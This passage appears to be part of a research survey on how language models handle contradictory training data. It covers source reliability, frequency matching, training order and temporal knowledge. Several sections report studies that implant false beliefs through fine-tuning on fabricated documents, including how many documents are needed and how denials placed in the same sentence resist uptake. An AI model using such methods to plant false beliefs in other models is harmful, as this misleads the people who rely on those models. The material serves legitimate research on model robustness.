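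*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removes the source names. Each training example contains two subject-attribute pairs, such as "Anya, Princeton, Boris, Riga". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are drawn at random. The first pair therefore indicates whether to expect the correct attribute in the second.

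If there are many possible attributes, using this clue lowers the loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The researchers worked out how a network with a single attention layer can use the clue. In the simplified version they analyzed, each subject has its own attribute and the vectors for different words are at right angles. The network processes the example above in four steps:

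1. The token "Anya" adds a vector for the attribute the model has memorized, Princeton, and subtracts the vector for Anya.
2. The token "Princeton" adds the vector for the subject it belongs to, Anya, and subtracts the vector for Princeton.
3. These terms cancel. If the text had paired Anya with Boston instead, the vectors for Anya, Princeton, Boston and Boston's usual subject would all remain.
4. A normalization step rescales the combined vector to a fixed length. After a true pair, little remains except the prediction for Boris, so rescaling makes that prediction strong. After a false pair, the leftover vectors take up much of the length, and the prediction is weaker.

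If all four terms have a weight of 1, the squared length of what remains from the first pair is 0 when the pair is true and 4 when it is false. In general, a true pair reduces the squared length by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the subject vectors and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on the attribute vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that normalization also makes true and false examples linearly separable in this network once the first attribute has appeared, and that they are not separable without it.

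They then trained all the weights of a small network on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. The network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. At that point, it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. A linear probe began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the probability of the correct attribute after a false pair fell. The network still predicted the memorized attribute after a true pair, so the contradictions had made its use of the fact depend on the preceding text without erasing the fact.

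The separation never appeared in these fully trained networks when every training example was true. When only one example in 1,000 was false, it appeared, but later. The researchers saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers on real facts written as sentences, with one type of fact at a time.

In this work, "true" means consistent with most of the training examples. The network has no information about the world, and the correct attribute is special only because it appears with its subject far more often than any other. If the corpus had usually paired Anya with a false birthplace, the same mechanism would treat that birthplace as true. Joshi and colleagues' setup is similar, because they randomly chose which meaning of each operator counted as true. Their probe separated two groups of sources, but nothing in the data identified either group as honest.

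The mechanism also depends on false statements occurring together. Ravfogel and colleagues used labels on events in 2,913 news articles to support this. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that errors cluster in real text, because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so even an accurate denial counts as false.

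### Contradictions within a document

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied contradictions within a single document. (A different group measured knowledge entropy.) They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They then tested whether the model could recall a fact from its weights, whether it could find a fact about a new person in the prompt, and which source it followed when the weights and the prompt disagreed.

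When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use information in the prompt. A model learned both skills when each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. However, this second model followed the prompt whenever the prompt contradicted a fact it had learned.

The researchers next replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in the leading paragraph with wrong ones and left the later paragraph correct. Even at 1%, once the model had learned the facts well, it relied on its weights when they conflicted with the text. A likely reason is that the consistent corpus contained no conflicts, so training on it did not favor the weights over the text. In the corpus with errors, the later paragraph always had the usual value, so relying on the weights gave the better prediction in every conflict. The result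 might differ if the later paragraph were sometimes the wrong one.

The contradictions hardly changed the model's stored confidence. Without a prompt, the average probability of the correct value was 0.998 after consistent training and 0.997 after training with 1% errors. Frequency matching would predict almost the same probabilities, because at most one statement in 200 was wrong. Kim and colleagues report this measure only for these two conditions, so their results do not show how higher error rates affect stored confidence.

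The errors had a side effect when every person appeared equally often. The model gradually stopped using the prompt, even for people who were not in its training data and about whom it had nothing stored. Uneven frequencies reduced this problem. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about new people from the prompt at the end of training. In the uneven corpus, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank:

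| Error rate in the leading paragraph | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

According to the researchers, the model has to keep using the text because it cannot recall facts about rare people well. With uneven frequencies and 1% errors, the model gave the value stored in its weights for the most frequent people and the value in the prompt for the rarest. For some rare people, it gave the prompt's value when the two conflicted, even though it could recall the correct value without a prompt.

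Uneven frequency alone did not have this effect. When the prompt contradicted a stored fact about a person who appeared often in the training data, the model gave the stored value 97% of the time after training with 1% errors, but only 19.5% of the time after training without errors. Since 1% errors barely changed stored confidence in the earlier comparison, most of this difference probably comes from how the model weighs stored facts against the prompt. A test that puts a conflicting value in the prompt can therefore misrepresent how firmly a model has stored a fact.

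## Existing models given further training on contradictory documents

A pretrained model already has an answer to most well-known questions before it is trained on contradictory documents. The version it gives afterwards may depend on that earlier answer as well as on how often each version appears in the new documents. When the versions appear equally often, the style or source of the texts may determine which one the model gives.

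### Unequal numbers of true and false documents

Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on documents that covered only 52 well-known facts. For example, true documents gave the atomic number of gold as 79, and false ones gave it as 78. The documents came in five styles, from forum posts to academic prose. Training lasted about 12,000 steps with four texts in each, or several hundred texts per fact. Even when only 10% of the documents were false, each falsehood therefore appeared dozens of times.

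The researchers then questioned the models and counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither version. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they also measured the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's first-token probability to the false answer's. Positive log odds mean the true answer's first token is more likely. The table compares the measured log odds with frequency matching, which predicts ln(9), or about 2.2, when nine in ten documents are true.

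| False share of the documents | False answers, all model sizes | Log odds under frequency matching | Average log odds after training, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +2.2 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | no lower limit | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all shares of 50% or more, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%.

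The percentages of false answers look low partly because 25 to 35% of answers were ambiguous in most runs. In the 3-billion-parameter model's 10% run, 8% of answers were false and 64% were correct, so the false version made up 11% of the clear answers. If 30% of answers were ambiguous in the other runs, the false version made up about 39 to 47% of the clear answers at a 50% share, and about 79 to 91% at the two highest shares. Across all the facts, the answers roughly follow the frequencies in the new documents.

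Individual facts do not show frequency matching. If they did, every fact in the 50% run would have log odds near zero. Instead, the log odds typically varied between facts with a standard deviation of 3 to 6, so the model strongly preferred the true version of some facts and the false version of others. The averages at 10% and 90% are also further from zero than frequency matching predicts.

At a 50% share, the average log odds favored the false answer, although earlier knowledge should shift all the log odds toward the true one. This is only weak evidence that earlier knowledge has no protective effect, because the model showed little initial preference on this measure. After only 100 steps on all-false documents, the average was +0.51. Either those steps had removed most of the model's earlier preference, or the measure captured it poorly. Churina and colleagues also found that familiar,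 concrete facts shifted more than specialized or dated ones. Kaplan and colleagues' memory model would suggest the opposite, since it predicts that facts held with more confidence last longer.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the influence of earlier knowledge. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually began to answer in line with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. Across 24 claims, the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of success. Claims such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law" were the hardest to instill.

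### Sudden flips and gradual shifts

Churina and colleagues report that a model's preference for a fact often stayed the same over many checkpoints and then changed abruptly. They suggest that a false version remains latent until the model has seen it a critical number of times.

However, their test records only which version has the higher probability, so a steady decline in the true version's lead would also appear as no change followed by a sudden flip when the lead reached zero. In the all-false run, the 3-billion-parameter model's average log odds fell from +0.51 at step 100 to −4.78 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610, which is consistent with a fast early decline that later slowed.

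In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 statements per fact, their smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. In those 15, the true capital's average lead in log probability per token had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. In the other 18, a lead of 16.4 had become a deficit of 0.30. The two groups had shifted by almost the same amount, but a test of which answer was more probable would count the first as unaffected and the second as reversed.

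There is no clear threshold in the share of false documents. Churina and colleagues describe 50% as too low for a complete reversal, but they tested only four shares, and the results at all four are consistent with a gradual increase in false answers.

### Using the false version in other tasks

The false versions also affected models' explanations and their answers in another language. When Churina and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to explain its answer about helium, its output was that the atomic number is 4 because helium has 4 protons. Correct answers also became less common in Russian, which was not in the training documents, but more of the answers that replaced them were ambiguous than in English.

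Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false fact changes a decision that depends on it. In their game, a model answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick the country's capital from eight cards. They trained a control model on the same number of true statements in the same positions.

After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests. But the rule picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. The rule can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the effect, but most of the gap between the direct tests and the games was already present in the models' answers. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false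 one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for the controls.

Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects. Llama models trained on documents saying cakes bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, also used the false temperature in tasks such as writing oven software. The variety of the documents probably explains part of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used template sentences, while Slocum and colleagues used invented textbooks, news articles and academic papers that also described the consequences of each claim. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the variety but kept the number of documents at 40,000, the models' direct answers hardly changed, though the models used the claim less in indirect tasks. This matches the earlier finding that repeating a statement teaches a model to recite a fact more than to reason with it.

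A model can also learn one part of a false account without the rest. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that independently varied the number of people and the wording. The number was either 24, the correct count of people charged over deliberately lit fires, or 183. The wording was either "charges", which was correct, or "arrests for arson". Models trained on the arrest wording described arrests for arson in 58% of answers with the correct number and 67% with the inflated one. Models trained on the charges wording never did, even if they had learned the number 183.

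Training on a narrow set of documents can damage a model whether or not the documents are true. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 4.4 percentage points after training on false capitals, only 0.3 points more than after training on true ones. Churina and colleagues, however, attribute a severe loss in commonsense reasoning to the false content, because a model trained without it declined only modestly. They report the loss mainly relative to the variation between measurements, so its practical size is hard to judge.

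### Equal numbers in different styles

A model that matches frequencies should favor neither of two equally common versions of a fact. Li and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 invented people, giving each person five texts in one style and five conflicting texts in another. The texts covered birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. GPT-4 helped to write 50 templates for each style. A newspaper text might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing", while a novel might begin "Once upon a time".

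The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B on these texts for five passes, or 25 exposures to each version. They then compared the probabilities of short statements such as "Olivia Hamilton worked for" followed by each employer. To check whether the style of the test mattered, they repeated it with statements written like a novel:

| Version that won, and its rival | Plain test statements | Novel-style test statements |
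|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | not tested |

The model preferred the version of a fact given in formal styles over the one given in informal styles even when the test was written like a novel, so similarity between the training texts and the test cannot alone explain the preference. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the texts also preferred the newspaper version, in 57.2% and 60.1% of pairs.

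The results for individual details are less stable. In the comparison between newspapers and novels, the newspaper version won 80.1% of pairs for birth dates with the plain test but 57.0% with the novel-style test. For the subject studied, its share rose from 63.7% with the plain test to 83.5% with the novel-style test. The averages over five details are therefore more reliable than the result for any single detail.

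These win rates also do not measure how far the probabilities are from an even split, since a lead of 51% to 49% for every person would produce a 100% win rate. The experiment shows that style can affect which of two equally frequent claims the model gives the higher probability, but it does not show how large a difference in frequency a formal style could overcome.

One possible explanation is that formal text is easier to learn from. When each model trained on only one style, with no contradictions, those trained on newspaper or scientific text learned faster and reached higher final accuracy. Li and colleagues propose that models instead favor kinds of text that have tended to agree with the rest of their training data.

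### Agreement with other texts

To test that explanation, they labeled texts with their invented newspaper names, which the model had not seen in pretraining. The names came from two groups, A and B, and the 1,000 people were also in two groups.

For people in the evidence group, the model trained on one text from an A newspaper and a conflicting text from a B newspaper. It also trained on neutral texts without a source, some of which agreed with A and some with B. For people in the test group, it trained on only one text from each side, so neither version was more frequent.

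When the neutral texts in the evidence group were split 5:5 between A and B, the model's preference in the test group was close to 50%. As the split became more uneven, the model increasingly preferred the source with the larger share for all five details. At 9:1, this preference grew over repeated passes through the data and leveled off at about the tenth. It also appeared when the labels were volume numbers instead of names.

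Counting statements across people can explain this result, though counting them separately for each person cannot. The test statements had no source label, so they resembled the neutral texts. In the 9:1 condition, nine in ten neutral texts agreed with newspapers from group A. A model that has learned this regularity should assign a higher probability to unlabeled statements that agree with group A, whoever they are about. As in the small models trained from scratch, "reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the majority.

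Li and colleagues then applied the method to the preference for newspapers over novels. Adding neutral texts about other people that agreed equally often with the newspapers and the novels removed the preference. When nine in ten of these texts agreed with the novels, the model preferred the novel version. If the model had preferred the newspaper version only because it was easier to learn, adding balanced texts about other people should have made little difference.

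This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can create, erase or reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It is only indirect evidence that the original preference arose the same way, because the researchers did not vary the model's pretraining data.

Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they changed the apparent credibility of their documents. The models adopted the false claims about equally well when invented people and institutions were replaced with famous ones or removed. Replacing technical language with plain language reduced uptake somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

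The two results are compatible because all the new documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment supported the same version. A weak preference for credible sources may determine which of two equally frequent versions a model favors, but make little difference when 40,000 documents agree.

### Two earlier experiments on source reliability

Two research groups had already studied learned source reliability in 2023. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For each chatbot, a source called TechNews described one task, such as answering in German, and another called BusinessNews described a different one. For 40 of the chatbots, the model also trained on unlabeled descriptions that matched one of the two sources. The researchers then asked which task each of the other 20 performed:

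| Share of unlabeled descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Each of the 20 test chatbots had one description from each source, so counting the descriptions for each fact would again give a tie. The model instead followed the source that had agreed with the unlabeled descriptions of other chatbots. At 75% agreement, it followed TechNews far more than 75% of the time, as one would expect from a model that learns the frequency and then gives the more probable answer. At 50%, neither source had an advantage, and the result of 60% may be due to chance because it averages only five runs with 20 chatbots.

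That experiment put the evidence about the sources and the statements to be judged in the same training set. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) separated them. In the first stage, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on definitions of nonsense aliases for famous people, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that serves as the source. It also trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, while those with another tag never did.

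In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about these aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs.

The model saw both kinds of definition the same number of times and learned to predict them about equally well, with almost identical training losses. But it used one kind more than the other to answer questions. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. The first stage must therefore have changed the effect of later training, which doesn't follow from either the number of statements or Berglund and colleagues' result.

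The effect depended on how well the tag predicted agreement. When both tags were right half the time, they made no difference. At 95% correspondence, the tag mattered more than the evidence about a particular alias. The model relied more on a wrong definition with the usually reliable tag than on a correct one with the usually unreliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two mechanisms, one of which is that the model stores the tag with the definition and checks it when answering. This is unlikely, because a linear probe on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag the alias's definition had used.

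In the other explanation, the first stage changes how training on a definition affects related answers. If the gradients for a definition and for a question about it point in nearly the same direction, a training step on the definition also improves the answer. The researchers measured these gradients before the model had trained on the new definitions and found that their directions were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, as this explanation predicts. They do not know what causes the similarity.

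When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it answered better if the alias's definition had carried a new tag than if it had carried the reliable one. This does not fit the idea that the model had learned to favor the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain the result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both groups' results as the model inferring which source best accounts for the other training data. That describes the behavior well, but a model could produce it in at least two ways. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, the model could learn a general rule about unlabeled descriptions. In the two-stage experiment, the model's earlier training also changed how it learned from new documents.

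### Documents that call a claim false

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a document that describes a false claim and then denies it still counts as an exposure to the claim. Such a fact-check is more explicit than a source label, which only implies that a statement may be wrong. One of the six claims tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics.

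Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on invented reports of a set of claims. Several sentences before and after each report warned that it was fabricated. The model's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% afterwards. When the reports had no warnings, the figure after training was 92.4%. The model could understand the warnings, since its answers agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time when the documents with warnings were in its prompt.

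The position of the denial mattered more than its strength. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not stop the model from agreeing with it. Corrections that named the true winner of the 100m lowered agreement to 39.9%. But when the documents put the denial in the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", agreement was 0% for that claim and 7% for the other claim tested, that an invented man worked as a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim in open answers but still completed some sentences about the man with "dentist".

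At least in this kind of training, a document that repeats a false claim and denies it in a separate sentence counts almost the same as one that asserts it, but a document that denies the claim in the same sentence does not.

A model does not seem to have to treat the claims as true to predict the documents well. When the researchers added training answers that denied one of the claims, a smaller Qwen model reached the same loss on new documents as it did without those answers, and still denied the claim. But when they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon began to affirm the claim again.

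This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models learned to use source labels. In those experiments, other texts about the same subjects showed which label agreed with the rest of the data. In Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, no other texts showed that the warnings were informative. This difference may not be the whole explanation, because Mayne and colleagues also tried on a small scale to teach a model what the warnings meant, with mixed or negative results.

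### From fine-tuning to pretraining

In these experiments, the contradictory facts make up a much larger part of the training data than they would in pretraining. Every example in every batch used to train Churina and colleagues' models was a text about one of 52 facts. In a real corpus, statements about one fact are much further apart, and a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely. A falsehood that makes up 10% of the statements about a fact in pretraining might therefore have a weaker effect than it does here, or none.

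The shares also exclude the original pretraining texts, most of which probably gave the true version. The nearly even split in answers at a 50% share therefore suggests that recent documents affect the model's answers more than older ones. It is weak evidence about models trained from scratch on a corpus in which half of all statements are false, the case that Krestnikov and others tested.

Batch size could also matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the advantage of the reliable tag shrank as batch size increased, and effectively disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell overall, so batch size may have affected learning in general rather than the use of tags in particular. Still, pretraining uses far larger batches than most fine-tuning experiments do, and nobody has shown that the effect persists at that scale.

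A larger and more varied corpus could make source reliability easier or harder to learn. Berglund and colleagues point out that it gives a model more facts to search through, but also richer knowledge to connect them to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran only one direct test without pretraining, using a model with 19 million parameters outside its vocabulary layers and a toy task in which aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99. The model again made more use of definitions with the reliable tag, but the effect was weak.

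## Experiments on training order: earlier and later versions

When researchers train an existing model on false documents, those documents come after most of the true ones. Their effect could come from their number, their position in training, or both. An experiment that reorders the documents can separate the two. It suits facts that change over time, such as a person's employer, because the later version is the correct one.

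### Invented careers in two orders

Zhao and Zhu's invented people have careers that run from 2000 to 2024. In a typical record for 2010, John Ivy Bi, born on December 17, 1979 in Moreno Valley, has studied photography at Bowdoin College and works at Under Armour in San Jose. Birth dates and birthplaces never change. Over a person's 1,000 records, the university and subject change about three times each, and the employer and its city about ten times.

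The researchers trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million parameters for five epochs on each of their six corpora. The corpora differ in the order of their records and in whether all, half or none of the records begin with the year. The larger models trained on records about more people.

On questions that named a year, the model trained on dated records in chronological order was accurate only for the period it had just trained on. For example, its accuracy for 2005 rose when training reached the 2005 records and fell as training moved on. This happened in every epoch, so repeating the records did not teach the model the whole history. The model trained on the same records in shuffled order did well on every year tested, even before the first epoch ended.

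The 110-million-parameter model trained on half-dated, shuffled records answered 98% of dated questions correctly but only 25% of undated ones, for which only the latest value counts as correct. A model trained on either of the two corpora with no dates can't learn which year a question refers to. Training on them in chronological order still makes the model favor values from the most recent records, while shuffled training gives it no reason to prefer them.

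The 25% score is close to what a model would get by always giving the most frequent value. If a person's changes fall at random points, the last of four universities has the most records about a quarter of the time, and the last of eleven employers about one time in eleven. The average over the four changing attributes is about 17%, or slightly more if some people change less often than others. The researchers did not report which wrong values the model gave, but the score suggests that after shuffled training it usually gives the most frequent value, even if that value is out of date.

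### Why chronological training teaches so little about dates

Zhao and Zhu explain the difference by calculating how much a model can lower its loss by using the year. Take a stretch of consecutive training records. Let I be the fact in question (a person and an attribute), Y the year and V the value. A model that ignores the year does best by frequency matching. Its average loss is then the entropy H(V | I), which measures in bits how uncertain the value is once the fact is known. The lowest loss for a model that uses the year is H(V | I, Y). The saving is

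R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I).

The last term is the mutual information between value and year, given the fact.

Suppose someone works for employer A for 15 years and employer B for 10, with the same number of records each year. In a shuffled corpus, the best probabilities without the year are 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits.

With the year, the loss is zero, so learning to use dates reduces the loss by 0.971 bits per statement. In chronological training, every record in a short stretch from the middle of the first job names A, so a model can reach zero loss there by predicting A whatever the date. The year helps only in the few stretches that include the change of job.

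In the chronological corpora, consecutive records about the same person give the same value about 99% of the time, compared with about 20% after shuffling. For the 110-million-parameter model's dated corpus, the researchers calculated a saving of at most 0.01 bits per record in a chronological stretch and 0.69 bits in a corresponding shuffled one.

Training order does not change the lowest possible loss over the whole corpus, and a model needs the year to reach that loss with either order. But each training step responds only to the current batch and a few recent ones, and in chronological training, learning about dates does almost nothing to reduce the loss on those batches. This explains why the chronological model did not learn the history in five epochs, though it does not prove that such a model never could.

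The chronological model did process the year to some extent. To see where the date began to affect the answer, the researchers copied internal activations from a question about 2024 into the same question about an earlier year. The date had a strong effect from the first attention layer in the shuffled model, while in the chronological model its effect was weaker and built up gradually through the layers. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations can also carry a trace of when it trained on something. Such a trace is not enough by itself to produce the right employer for 2005.

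### The cost of changing a fact again

Zhao and Zhu next measured how many training steps it takes to correct a fact in each model. To change John Ivy Bi's employer from Google to PepsiCo, they trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on a sentence that named PepsiCo. They stopped when PepsiCo became more probable than the value the model had previously favored. The table gives the median number of steps:

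| Parameters | Records with dates | Chronological | Shuffled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | None | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| | Half | 53 | 75 | 29% |
| | All | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 350 million | None | 50 | 116 | 57% |
| | Half | 50.5 | 94 | 46% |
| | All | 55 | 90 | 39% |
| 682 million | None | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| | Half | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| | All | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

The saving is larger in the bigger models because the shuffled ones became harder to update, while the chronological ones still needed only about 50 steps. Chronological models also needed 29 to 54% fewer steps to learn facts about people who were not in the corpus. The models had never trained on any values for these people, so weaker retention of old values cannot be the whole explanation.

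The researchers derived a formula for the number of steps:

N = D / (η A ‖g₀‖₁).

D is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the favored value and the new one. The learning rate is η, and ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient over all the adapter's weights. In its first step, the optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by about η in the direction that makes the new value more probable, so the step narrows the gap by about η‖g₀‖₁. Dividing the gap by this amount estimates the number of steps needed to close it, and the constant A corrects for later steps narrowing the gap more than the first. The researchers fitted A once, at 1.27, and the predicted and observed numbers of steps correlated at 0.91.

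With undated records and 110 million parameters, the chronological model started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's and a gradient 2.82 times as large. From these values, the formula predicts 55% fewer steps, but the observed reduction was 42%. The prediction is too high partly because shuffled models speed up more during an update, which a single value of A cannot capture. Under the formula, the reduction comes mainly from the larger initial gradient, but the formula does not explain why chronological training produces a larger gradient.

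### Web snapshots in order of date

Real web pages mix old and new information and seldom state when a fact was true. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens from snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained one on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, with about 315 billion tokens for each year, and the other on snapshots from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order.

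For the test, the researchers collected 7,167 questions whose answers changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The model had to rank four answers, and the wrong ones were often correct for neighboring years. Random guessing would score about 25%. The final chronological model scored as follows:

| Year in the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
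| 2018 | 34.1% |
| 2019 | 33.2% |
| 2020 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | 33.8% |
| 2022 | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 38.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

The shuffled model's accuracy peaked on questions about 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to chance for 2024, although its corpus included snapshots from that year. Its earlier checkpoints had nearly the same pattern, so more training on shuffled text did not correct it. Each checkpoint of the chronological model did best on questions about the year just before its training data ended.

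The chronological model's advantage on recent facts is clear but modest. When choosing between two answers to questions about 2024, it was right about 58% of the time. It also did better on subjects that appear more often on the web. When it wrote its own answers about 2024, its average score for word overlap with the correct answer was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half.

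However, the models lost some older facts, though the loss was smaller when they wrote their own answers. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover these facts by averaging the weights of the yearly checkpoints, but every average they tried did worse than the final model for every year from 2018 to 2025. They also replaced half of the text in the last 30,000 steps with pages from 2020, which slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on older facts but lowered it for 2021 to 2025.

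On a broad set of tests of language understanding and general knowledge, the shuffled model led for the first half of training. The chronological model caught up in the final third and finished level or slightly ahead. Better data may have helped it. When the researchers finished training the 2021 checkpoint on text from 2024 instead of 2021, its general score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. The final scores show that chronological training can produce a capable model, but they don't rule out an effect of order on general ability.

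The two runs also cover different years, which complicates the comparison of dated facts. Only the chronological model trained on pages from 2025, which include further reports about 2024. But if the shuffled corpus was divided evenly among its five years, it had about 500 billion tokens from 2024, compared with 315 billion in the chronological corpus. The chronological checkpoints that stopped before 2025 also did best on recent facts, so the extra year cannot explain the whole pattern. The mismatch matters more for older facts, because only the chronological model trained on snapshots from 2018 and 2019.

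### Why knowledge lags behind the data cutoff

Shuffled models probably do best on older facts because their training data repeats those facts more often. Suppose ten new pages name a team's current coach each year from 2020 to 2024, every page stays online, and a corpus combines five annual snapshots without removing repeated pages. The pages from 2020 appear five times and those from 2024 only once, so a coach appointed at the start of 2024 accounts for 10 of 150 statements. Under frequency matching, the model would give that coach a probability of about 7% when the question has no date.

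Removing duplicates weakens this effect, and Fabre and colleagues filtered out repeated text. They suggest repetition only as a possible explanation and did not count the statements about each fact. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and found which month's versions each model predicted best.

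The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its corpus were versions from before 2023, many of them from web snapshots. The filters meant to remove duplicates often missed pages that differed only slightly.

Pythia's standard corpus contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the model best predicted versions from that month. When its developers trained it on a deduplicated corpus, it best predicted versions from an earlier date. Repeating the newer version had therefore made the model more up to date, although deduplication also changed other parts of the corpus.

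A single cutoff date can hide this lag. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' cutoffs by testing them directly, and it detected two cutoffs for several models. It estimated February 2023 and December 2024 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose developer gives a cutoff of January 2025.

Repetition would matter less if models could link each statement to its date, but most text doesn't make this easy. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models on shuffled news from 2010 to 2018, in which only 3.9% of sentences mentioned a year from that period. A model trained without added dates often gave the more prominent answer whatever the year. For example, it named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011 instead of David Cameron.

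Dhingra and colleagues added the publication year to each training example, which raised the average score on changing facts from 28.1 to 29.6, as measured by word overlap with the correct answer. The gain is small, perhaps partly because an article's publication date is not always the date of the events it describes. Dates helped more when the researchers updated the models with news from 2019. The model with dates lost little of its older knowledge when new articles made up at most 60% of the training mix, while the model without dates lost some at every proportion tested.

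### Learning-rate decay and repeated passes

The effect of order also depends on the learning rate at the point where the later version appears. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with solutions in two incompatible conventions. The training set had 864 examples of each convention, and the model trained on every example three times. Ten runs differed only in the order of the examples.

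When the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, the second convention made up 41 to 49% of the correct solutions in nine of the ten orders. It made up 87% in the tenth, where the model finished all three passes through the first convention before starting the second. That run restarted the learning-rate schedule for the second convention, so the later examples benefited from a high rate.

Order mattered much more when the learning rate was constant. Among eight orders that mixed or alternated the conventions, the spread in results grew from 4 to 22 percentage points. Another order went through all of the first convention and then all of the second in each of the three passes. With this order, the share of solutions in the second convention was about 32 percentage points higher with a constant rate than with a falling one.

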